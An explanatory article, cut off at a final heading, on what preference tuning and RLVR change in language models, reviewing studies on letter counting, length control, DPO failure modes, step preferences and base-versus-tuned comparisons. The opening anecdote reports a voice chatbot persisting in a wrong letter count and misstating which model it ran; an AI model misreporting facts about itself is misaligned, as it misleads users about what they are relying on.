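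In a public chatbot, a reasoning model can help only if the question is sent to it. In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" letter by letter and then insisted that it had three e's, when it has four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the chatbot had told Husk it was running GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. It did not delegate even after Husk objected repeatedly. Counting letters looks easy, so a system that reserves its stronger model for hard questions may send these to the weaker one.

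The video also shows that a model can spell out a word and still miscount its letters. The voice model listed all nine letters, including the four e's, but repeated its answer of 3. It did not keep a running total, as Anthropic's instruction had required.

### Running a program

The most dependable fix is to have the chatbot write a short program and run it. Larni and colleagues point out that character tasks are simple for deterministic programs, and the models in Xu and Ma's tests could already write such programs in 2024. A line of code that counts the r's in a string checks every character and returns the same total on every run, whether the string is a familiar word or a thousand random letters. The total doesn't depend on the probability the model would have given to "2" or "3".

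Tuning still matters because the model has to recognise that the question calls for a program, which it may not do if it has learned to answer short questions immediately. It also has to copy the word into the program exactly. If a user asks how many r's are in "strawberrry" and the model corrects the spelling as it writes the code, the program will return 3 instead of 4.

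## Experiments that train models on preferences or examples to count and calculate

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed what training, if any, they used for their fixes. Researchers can learn more by choosing the training data themselves and then testing the model on something they left out of it. Most of the preferences in these experiments come from an automatic measurement or a known answer rather than from people, but developers also use the same training methods with human judgements.

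### A preference for more headings

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns through DPO from a difference in number. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers with different numbers of bold section headings. The preferred answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, both fewer than the model usually wrote. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer before training to 81.1 after, when it was turning nearly every word into a heading.

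| Training | Sections in preferred or example answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |

In the controls, pairs with equal numbers of sections left the average almost unchanged, so whether DPO adds headings depends on the data. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated the headings. Training the model to imitate the three-section answers, with no rejected answers for comparison, lowered its average towards three.

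The model had learned to write more headings rather than exactly three. A preference for three over two fits "write exactly three", "write at least three" and "write as many as possible" equally well, because no pair penalises a fourth heading. The model can lower the DPO loss on every pair by making headings more probable everywhere, without keeping count. To teach the number three, the data would also need pairs that prefer three sections to four. Even then, the model might learn to write roughly three without counting them. Training on examples with nine sections did not teach an exact number either, and produced an average of 24.6 sections.

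Answers with 81 headings must have been extremely rare before training, so shifting probabilities can produce behaviour that looks new. Ordinary chatbots may extrapolate in the same way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters and reward models favour longer answers even when quality is equal, and that DPO on these preferences makes answers longer.

Geng and colleagues also tested preference pairs whose answers differed in general quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter one, so the preferred answers were no better than it could already write. Its accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rose from 83.7 to 84.2 per cent, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered accuracy to 82.9. The rise amounts to about seven more correct answers on 1,319 test problems and could be chance,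 though the average over eight benchmarks also rose slightly. If the gain is real, the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of mistakes the smaller model makes, which would improve its arithmetic without teaching it a new method.

### Training for a requested length

A model asked for a 200-character answer has to aim for that number, and writing more will not help. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to do this. They took questions and answers from a large collection of chats and added a sentence to each question requesting an answer exactly as long as the existing one. They specified the length as a number of characters, a number of letters and digits without spaces, a speaking time in seconds or a printed length in centimetres.

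In Schenke and Baumann's experiment, the model missed the requested length by 108 per cent on average before training. Supervised fine-tuning on 128,000 examples reduced this error to 7.6 per cent, and two more passes reduced it to 6.05. They then trained the resulting model further with each of three other methods. DPO lowered the average error to 4.64 per cent, although it did worse than the fine-tuned model on lengths measured in characters and speaking time. ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation, lowered it to 3.12. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, raised it to 7.16, but it had only 8,000 training samples while the other two had 32,000. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for 102 of the 105 percentage points by which the best model improved.

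Two further results suggest that the trained models kept their average error to 3 per cent through a good sense of how long an answer looks rather than by careful counting. They could not meet requests for a number of words, a measure missing from their training, and they failed at lengths outside the range they had trained on. When Schenke and Baumann asked for the air-speed of an unladen swallow in exactly 100 characters, the ORPO model wrote 105. It wrote 318 characters when asked for 300, but 106 when asked for 50 and 74 when asked for 10.

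The model behaves more as if it had learned which lengths go with which requests than as if it had learned to count. A person who could count characters would have little trouble counting words, and would find ten characters easier to count than 300. The four trained measures rise and fall together, so the model could use one rough estimate of length for all of them. That estimate should be useful for words too, but the model would have to relate it to word counts, which training had not covered.

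Later projects mostly address word counts more directly. *LARFT* (2026) uses a reward that falls in proportion to the error, so a 90-word answer to a request for 100 words receives 0.9. This gives the model credit for getting closer, but a good estimate receives nearly as much reward as an exact count. Other methods supply the running total. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), the model can call a tool that reports how many tokens it has written. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt that makes the model write a countdown number before each word and stop at zero. The countdown needs no training, much like Anthropic's instruction to number the letters.

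### Teaching GPT-4o to count one letter

The most direct test of letter counting used supervised fine-tuning. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 English words, each paired with the number of r's it contains. The examples gave only the final number, without spelling out the word or keeping a running total. They then tested the model on 7,790 other words, asking it to count a's and m's as well as r's. They also trained separate versions to count a's and m's. The table gives the percentage of test words that each version got wrong.

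| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Each version became very accurate at its own letter on words it had not trained on, so it had not just memorised the answers. Training on r also eliminated 86 per cent of the errors on m, but it reduced the errors on a only from 1,011 to 983. Training on m did not help with a at all, although training on a helped considerably with both r and m.

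A procedure for counting any letter should work for "a" as well as for "m". GPT-4o can spell words containing "a", since the version trained on that letter was wrong less than 0.5% of the time. The model trained on "r" therefore had a method that carried over to "m" but not to "a", which is less general than the procedure a person would have. Conde and colleagues take a more favourable view, concluding that the model was to some extent learning to count letters in general.

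They also suggest that the model might do so by learning how many r's each token contains and adding up the numbers. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model would need the values 1, 0 and 2, which make 3. This would be a real procedure that would work for long words and misspellings as well as for familiar words, as long as the model knew the value for every token.

The simplest form of the suggestion does not fit the table, because a model that had learned only a list of r counts, such as the number in "berry", would not have improved at counting m's. The 7,790 training words also probably did not include every token in the test words, since GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. The model must have drawn on what it already knew about spelling. Training may have taught it to look up spelling and add, which helps with several letters, while part of what it learned was specific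 to the trained letter. That would explain the partial transfer, but not why counting a's improved so little.

Other tests could narrow this down. Conde and colleagues trained and tested on words with an even spread of lengths, so their results do not show how the model handles strings longer than those it trained on. They also did not test random strings or misspellings, or report whether the remaining errors were too high or too low. Random strings would be especially useful because shortcuts can work well on real words. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured some of these shortcuts for a similar task. When the test words were matched only for length, a rule based on the amount of letter repetition in a word, ignoring which letter to count, was right 59 per cent of the time. When repetition was also held constant, the rule was right only 27 per cent of the time. No such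 simple rule would reach the 99 per cent accuracy of the r-trained GPT-4o, but a mixture of rules and partial counting could account for some of the gain on other letters.

The experiment also does not establish that fine-tuning created the skill. Xu and Ma had found that GPT-4o could already count letters almost perfectly when it reasoned in writing. Training made it much better at giving the number immediately, perhaps by moving that existing skill into its forward passes.

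A preference version of this experiment would use pairs in which "3" is preferred to "2" as the number of r's in "strawberry". Whether it would work as well depends partly on two weaknesses of DPO.

### Why DPO often leaves the wrong answer ahead

Preference-tuned models can still give rejected answers a higher probability than preferred ones, contrary to a common assumption. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On one standard dataset, four released preference-tuned models scored between 40 and 42 per cent. This is below the 50 per cent expected from chance, partly because preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. With an adjustment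 for length, the models scored 53 or 54 per cent.

The KL penalty explains only a small part of this. Chen and colleagues calculated what each model would score if training had reached the exact optimum. The typical score was between 73 and 99 per cent, depending on the model and the measure, so real training had stopped far short of that optimum.

To see why, they trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, which used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the loss kept falling. But when the model did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap in pairs it already ranked correctly.

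DPO permits this because it measures progress relative to the reference model. Let c be the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability divided by the preferred answer's probability, both under the reference model. If c is positive, the reference model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks it correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to

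log(1 + exp(−β × c)).

Before training, the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. For the bare answers "2" and "3" in the earlier strawberry example, c is log(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03, and with β at 0.1 the loss only has to fall to 0.64. But c adds up differences over all the tokens of an answer, so it can be much larger for long answers. If c is 50, the loss has to fall below 0.007. At that point, DPO's update for the pair is about 75 times weaker than at the start, because the update shrinks as the model moves in the right direction. Training usually ends before the loss gets that low.

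DPO should therefore be able to reverse the order of two bare numbers, but it may struggle to rank a long spelled-out count above a short wrong answer. Even then, spelled-out counts could together become more common than "2", because a count can be written in many ways and ranking accuracy compares only the exact wordings in the data. Chen and colleagues do not treat ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. In their experiments, it rose together with the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers, but only while the model stayed close to its reference. Later in training, ranking accuracy kept rising while the judge preferred the model's answers less often.

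Several later methods respond to these findings. *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, rather than on pairs it may never correct. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main measure of progress, but treats it as a guide to performance only while the model stays within a limited distance of the reference model. *RankAlign* (2025) trains a model to rank answers in the same order when it produces them as when it judges them, and leaves the reference model out of the loss. Adding it back made no difference or slightly worsened the results. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' account, although the task differs from ordinary preference tuning.

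### When both answers become less probable

DPO trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and this ratio can grow while both answers become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it even with a single prompt and two one-token answers, one preferred and one rejected. When they trained an OLMo model with a billion parameters to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more probable.

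A network scores each possible next token by comparing a list of numbers that represents the text so far with a similar list for that token. The better the match, the higher the token's probability. A DPO update shifts the text's list towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". Their lists have much in common, including their negative meaning, and what they share largely cancels out of the shift. What remains can point towards an unrelated token, or even one with the opposite meaning, and that token then gains more probability than "No" does.

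For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similarly the network represents two answers. The score identified the pairs that caused most of the displacement. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer one refusal of an unsafe request to another caused displacement that cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

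*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO update raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the current model implies it should, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that once the preferred answer is ahead, DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability faster than it raises the preferred answer's. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data.

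Counting could be particularly vulnerable. "3" and "2" are both small digits and probably have similar internal representations, so training a model to prefer "3" over "2" might make "4" more probable. None of these studies tested digits. Removing similar pairs from the training data would also be an awkward remedy, because a correct count and a nearly correct one are necessarily similar, and the model has to learn the small difference between them.

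### Preferences over whole solutions

Preference tuning has a better chance of teaching a procedure in arithmetic, because the answers can include written steps. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on about 7,500 problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Each preference pair contained a correct solution and a wrong one.

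They then trained the model with the DPO loss plus a second term that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution, which works against likelihood displacement. In each of three further rounds, the latest model wrote new solutions for the next set of pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on new GSM8K problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 63.5 |
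| Imitating the first round's preferred solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO with the added term, four rounds | 81.6 |

Plain DPO did worse than imitation. DPO applied to a model that had first imitated the correct solutions also did worse, scoring 60.3 per cent. The combined method did much better than either alone. Pang and colleagues recorded probabilities during training that may explain the difference. Imitation made the correct solutions more probable, but the probability of the wrong ones rose almost as much, presumably because they share so much text. Plain DPO widened the gap between the two but made the correct solutions less probable. Only the combined method made the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

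Repeating the training also helped more than adding data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy from 73.1 to 74.8 per cent, while a second round with fresh solutions instead raised it to 78.0. The gains then shrank, and the fourth round added only half a point.

Much of the improvement probably came from making an existing ability more reliable. When Pang and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem from the model before training and took the most common final answer, it was right 70.7 per cent of the time. This voting gained 15 of the 26 points that training gained, without changing any weights, so the model may already have favoured the right answer on most of the problems that training could have fixed. Training went further, and the final model reached 88.7 per cent with the same kind of voting. Some of the additional gain could have come from human-written solutions,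 which Pang and colleagues added to the preferred solutions so that every problem had at least one correct answer.

### Preferences over single steps

Comparing whole solutions gives the model little information about where a mistake occurred. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) points out that a wrong solution may agree with a correct one for many steps before it goes wrong. If those shared steps are worded identically, DPO's effects on them cancel. If they are worded differently, DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps in the wrong solution. DPO can also lower the probability of correct steps after the mistake. A solution that misses the twentieth letter in a count may add one correctly at every later letter and still reach the wrong total, and DPO would make those correct additions less probable.

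In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained models on preferences between single steps. A model wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and a person or GPT-4 found the first wrong step in each failed solution. The model then continued several times from the last correct step, and the researchers paired the wrong step with a preferred one from a continuation that reached the right answer. One problem asked for the smallest positive number that, when added to 4609, gives the same remainder as 2104 on division by 12. The failed solution correctly reached −2505, then added 12 × 210 to make it positive, but gave the result as 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divided −2505 by 12 and correctly found a remainder of 3.

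The rejected method would have worked if the model had added correctly, because 15 also leaves a remainder of 3. The pair therefore favors both correct arithmetic and the use of division instead of repeated addition. DPO could reduce the loss by making the model choose division more often, without improving its addition. Pairs that used the same method and differed only in the sum would train addition more directly.

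Lai and colleagues reported that training on about 10,000 such pairs improved scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The largest gain was in the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, which improved from 61.7 to 64.7 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 54.8 to 55.8. The gains on GSM8K were mostly smaller. These models had already trained on 299,000 worked solutions, so step preferences added a little to imitation, but the results do not show that they could replace it.

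The preferred steps also came from the models themselves. Lai and colleagues found that these steps worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4, which the model in training was unlikely to write and which were hard to make more probable with DPO. But a model that never continues correctly from a certain point cannot supply a preferred step there.

An independent test in *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found smaller benefits. It compared plain DPO, Step-DPO and the paper's own method on four models. The paper's method trains a separate model to score every step by how likely it is to belong to a solution with the right answer. DPO then gives more weight to the highest-scoring steps of a correct solution and the lowest-scoring steps of a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each version solved.

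| Starting model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

Plain DPO harmed three of the four models, and one model's score fell from 88 to 27 per cent. A fall that large suggests that training broke down, so it is weak evidence of what DPO does when it works. Step-DPO avoided such failures but added less than 2 points. All four models had already been trained on worked solutions.

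Xu and colleagues also tested the models on university science problems and on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, which were unlike the training problems. Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and raised it in two. Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven, mostly by 1 to 3 points. A better procedure for calculation should help wherever the same calculations occur, so the Step-DPO results suggest that much of its small gain was specific to the kind of problem used in training. The changes are too small to support a firm conclusion, since one of the two sets has only 272 problems. Taking the most common of 15 sampled answers raised the strongest model's accuracy more than any of these methods did. For the Qwen model trained with Full-Step-DPO, it raised accuracy from 89.3 per cent for a single answer to 93 per cent.

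*MDPO* (2025) extends step preferences by combining comparisons of whole solutions, inferences and single steps. *GPO* (2025) concentrates on the steps that most affect the outcome, and improved on plain DPO by 1 to 7 points. It also includes a proof that DPO on single steps, with both options drawn from the reference model, amounts to reweighting the probability of each step by how much it improves the expected result. As in the earlier example of a thirty-letter count, small changes at each step could still add up to complete solutions the reference model would almost never produce.

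A survey, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training on step preferences produces more faithful reasoning than training on only final answers, though accuracy scores alone cannot establish this. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first trains a model to choose a good strategy and can then add Step-DPO to correct individual steps. On problems similar to the training data, the strategy training gave the best results with only one generated answer per problem, but it did slightly worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem than methods that drew several answers from the untuned model.

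## Comparisons of a model before and after tuning

Some developers release both a tuned model and the model they started from, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. Some studies run both models on the same text and compare the probabilities they give to each next token. Others have both models attempt the same problems many times and count how many each solves at least once. Most recent studies of either kind examine reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, where a program can check thousands of answers, so they bear on preference tuning only indirectly.

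### Changes in style and variety

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) published an early comparison of a preference-tuned model with its base model in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7 per cent of these tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three.

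The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "sorry" and the "Thank" of "Thank you for asking". Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. In one answer, for example, the base model had the same first choices as the tuned model for the dog's breed ("Chihuahua"), weight and length. Two models tuned only on example answers showed much the same pattern, so it is not specific to preference tuning. Lin and colleagues took their results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

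But in this test the base model predicts each token from text that the tuned model has written. If the tuned model has begun a numbered list of the letters in "strawberry", the base model can easily predict the next line, even if it would rarely have started such a list itself. One changed token can also reverse an answer. If the tuned model writes "3" where the base model would most likely write "2" in a sentence of 20 tokens, the two match on 95 per cent of the tokens but give different counts. A high share of unchanged tokens is therefore weak evidence about whether a skill has changed.

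Tuning also makes a model's answers less varied. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible tokens a model chooses among at each step. They calculate it by averaging the entropy of the model's choices over the length of the answer and taking the exponential. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than base models. The difference was largest at the start of answers, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

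The outputs of base models became less varied in a similar way when the researchers supplied a short opening in the style of a tuned model. Much of the loss of variety may therefore follow from the first few words. If a model nearly always opens in the same way, the opening in effect determines whether it answers immediately or works through the problem. Its outputs will also vary less between attempts, which can look like the result of following a procedure, although a model that always guesses 2 is just as consistent.

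### What RLVR changes, token by token

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the first design to Qwen2.5-32B and two models that other teams had trained from it with RLVR. One, SimpleRL, came from a fairly conservative training method. The other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. They measured how much each trained model differed from the base model at every token of the trained model's solutions to competition problems. There was almost no difference at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for the DAPO model. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions.

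The positions that hardly changed often held digits or mathematical operators. The larger changes were often at function words and words that direct the reasoning, along with some fragments of equations. So when given the same partial solution, the two models mostly agreed on the next digit. RLVR seems to have changed the course of a solution more than its arithmetic.

Even at positions where the base and trained models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of cases under DAPO and over 90 per cent under SimpleRL. About 5 per cent of these first choices under DAPO, and almost none under SimpleRL, were tokens to which the base model had given a probability below 0.01. Meng and colleagues describe RLVR as selecting among options rather than inventing them, but add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter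 for the improvement.

They could matter a lot in a long solution. If a solution had 200 such positions, about ten would hold a token with a base probability below 0.01. The chance that the base model would choose all ten would be less than one in 10²⁰, though it might reach the same answer with different wording.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found similarly few changes in four pairs of Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The base model wrote the solutions, and the researchers recorded where the trained model ranked a different token first. At 1 to 4 per cent of positions, that token was still among the base model's top five, and on average it was about the base model's second choice. At only 0.01 to 0.12 per cent of positions, it came from outside the top five. The upper figure is about one token in a solution of 800. The changes were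 concentrated at positions where the base model's prediction was already uncertain.

### Replacing only the changed tokens

Tuning can change a token's probability without affecting accuracy, so several teams tested the changed tokens by swapping them between the two models. In Meng and colleagues' version, one model writes the solution and the other supplies a token only where the two models' probabilities differ enough. The table shows results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

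| Main writer | Source of the replacements | Tokens replaced per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 26 | under 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 45 | under 8.5 |

A few dozen tokens were enough to add or remove the whole benefit of SimpleRL. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were replaced, so no single token accounted for the benefit. Many of the base model's replacements looked reasonable to a human reader but still led to wrong solutions.

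In May 2026, Akgül and colleagues reported that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's score exactly. This was almost inevitable, because both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement writes out the trained model's own solution. Their more informative control inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 at the same positions. Accuracy was then no better than the base model's and often worse, so the specific tokens matter, not just the interruption.

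In an experiment from October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*) generated solutions using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with RLVR. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' most likely tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model got 10.0 per cent of attempts right, the trained model 19.3 per cent and the mixture 18.4 per cent. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens recovered roughly 90 per cent of the gain (margin of error 77 to 109 per cent). It also nearly doubled the length of the solutions, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

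Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came only from making likely solutions likelier. They sampled from the base model with its probabilities raised to the fourth power, which strongly favours solutions that were already likely. This recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the gain from RLVR on easier problems, but brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. RLVR had therefore changed the model more selectively than sharpening the whole distribution would.

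The small number of replacements does not show that the base model already had the skill and needed only a few hints, because a few tokens can contain exactly what the base model cannot work out. Suppose a base model counting through thirty letters writes each running total correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would finish only about 4 per cent of the counts without a mistake. If a reliable counter replaces each wrong total as it comes up, it will change about three tokens per string, and every count will be right. The corrected totals may well have been the base model's second most likely outputs. But the counter has to compute the right total at every step, which is the part of the task that the base model does badly.

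In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to correct a base model with 0.6 billion. Replacing about 8 per cent of the tokens, mostly early ones that set the plan of the solution, let the base model outperform its fully tuned version. The reasoning model was more than ten times as large, and some of its corrections could have been beyond the base model's ability. Sparse corrections can therefore depend on a skill that the corrected model lacks.

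A training experiment by Akgül and colleagues is better evidence that the base models already had most of what they needed. They sampled a few hundred solutions to tens of problems from a base model and sorted them by whether the answer was right. They then trained the model to prefer the tokens that led to right answers, but only at positions where its predictions had been uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks, the results matched or exceeded those of full RLVR. Tens of problems are very few for teaching mathematics, but they could be enough to make a model favor some of its existing tendencies over others.

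### Openings that start the reasoning

Fixing the first words of an answer is a cleaner test, because the same words begin every answer and so cannot contain a correction to a particular calculation. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the first token was a full stop with a blank line after it, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version of the model trained with RLVR. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent, about the level of its RLVR version.

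The team found these openings without answer keys. From 20 openings the model was already likely to produce, it chose the one after which repeated attempts agreed most often. RLVR had independently made the same openings more likely, raising their probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same text, the base and trained models assigned similar probabilities to tokens after the first two. Longer answers explain only part of the effect, since some other openings made Olmo write about twice as much as "Okay" did but lowered its accuracy.

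Wang and colleagues traced the effect to Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of next-token prediction on selected data. The data included reasoning written by other models, and 83 per cent of these passages began with "Okay". When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and ran a shortened version of mid-training, opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the same opening in a model trained on the unedited data.

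For these models and problems, much of the gain from RLVR was elicitation in a strict sense, because a fixed word brought out the same ability without changing any weights. Researchers can also elicit reasoning from a base model by altering its activations. But the chicken experiment shows that crediting such abilities to training on ordinary text can be misleading. Olmo's base model had trained on many worked solutions before any stage that its developers called tuning. It may have learned procedures by imitating these solutions, much as it could have in supervised fine-tuning.

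The opening did less on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues made their Qwen model begin with "Alright", accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from RLVR. Replacing later tokens as well added another 5.2 percentage points. With the same opening but the base model's own most likely tokens inserted where the base and trained models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. So the trained model's particular choices helped more than removing some randomness did. The two teams used different models and allowed answers of different lengths, which could also explain why one found a larger effect.

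The trained model's later choices also depended on context. It wrote "Wait" about six times per solution, usually before checking something, while the base model almost never did. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so the word helps only where there is something to check.

The base model failed 19 of the 120 problems in all 16 attempts, while the mixture of the two models solved each at least once. These problems come closest to showing a new ability. Zhang and colleagues examined the 38 successful solutions, which contained about 240 replacements each. Three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and only 2 per cent changed numbers. Some of the new numbers corrected a value that broke a condition stated in the problem.

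Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. In a separate run with many more samples, the base model solved 31 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts and 62 per cent within 256, so it could solve nearly half of the problems it missed at first. The mixture's 38 successes came from 304 attempts, a success rate of 12.5 per cent. The replacements made some solutions more common but did not give the model a dependable way of solving these problems. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their findings do not establish that RLVR created solutions unavailable to the base model.

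### Success in many attempts

The second design tries to find out directly what the earlier model could do, by giving it many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaging this over all problems gives the model's score. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

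1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one.

A model that leads when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small can fall behind when k is large. Suppose a trained model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while its base model solves each problem one time in ten. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 50 per cent to 10. With 256 attempts, the base model solves practically every problem, while the trained model still solves half.

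Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this kind of reversal for models from several families on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RLVR version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions faster but does not take it beyond the reasoning of its base model.

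Yue and colleagues base their argument partly on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model on average per token. The trained model's solutions were among the less surprising ones to the base model, so they inferred that the base model could have written them. This test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 under the base model, has a perplexity of 1.11. If five of the tokens have a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, but the base model becomes about 600 trillion times less likely to write that solution.

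Supervised training gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems with RLVR and with supervised training. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RLVR version scored 41 per cent and the supervised version 36. With 256 attempts, the RLVR version scored 55 per cent and the supervised version 67. One would expect this if RLVR can directly strengthen only what a model already samples.

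### The reply from longer training

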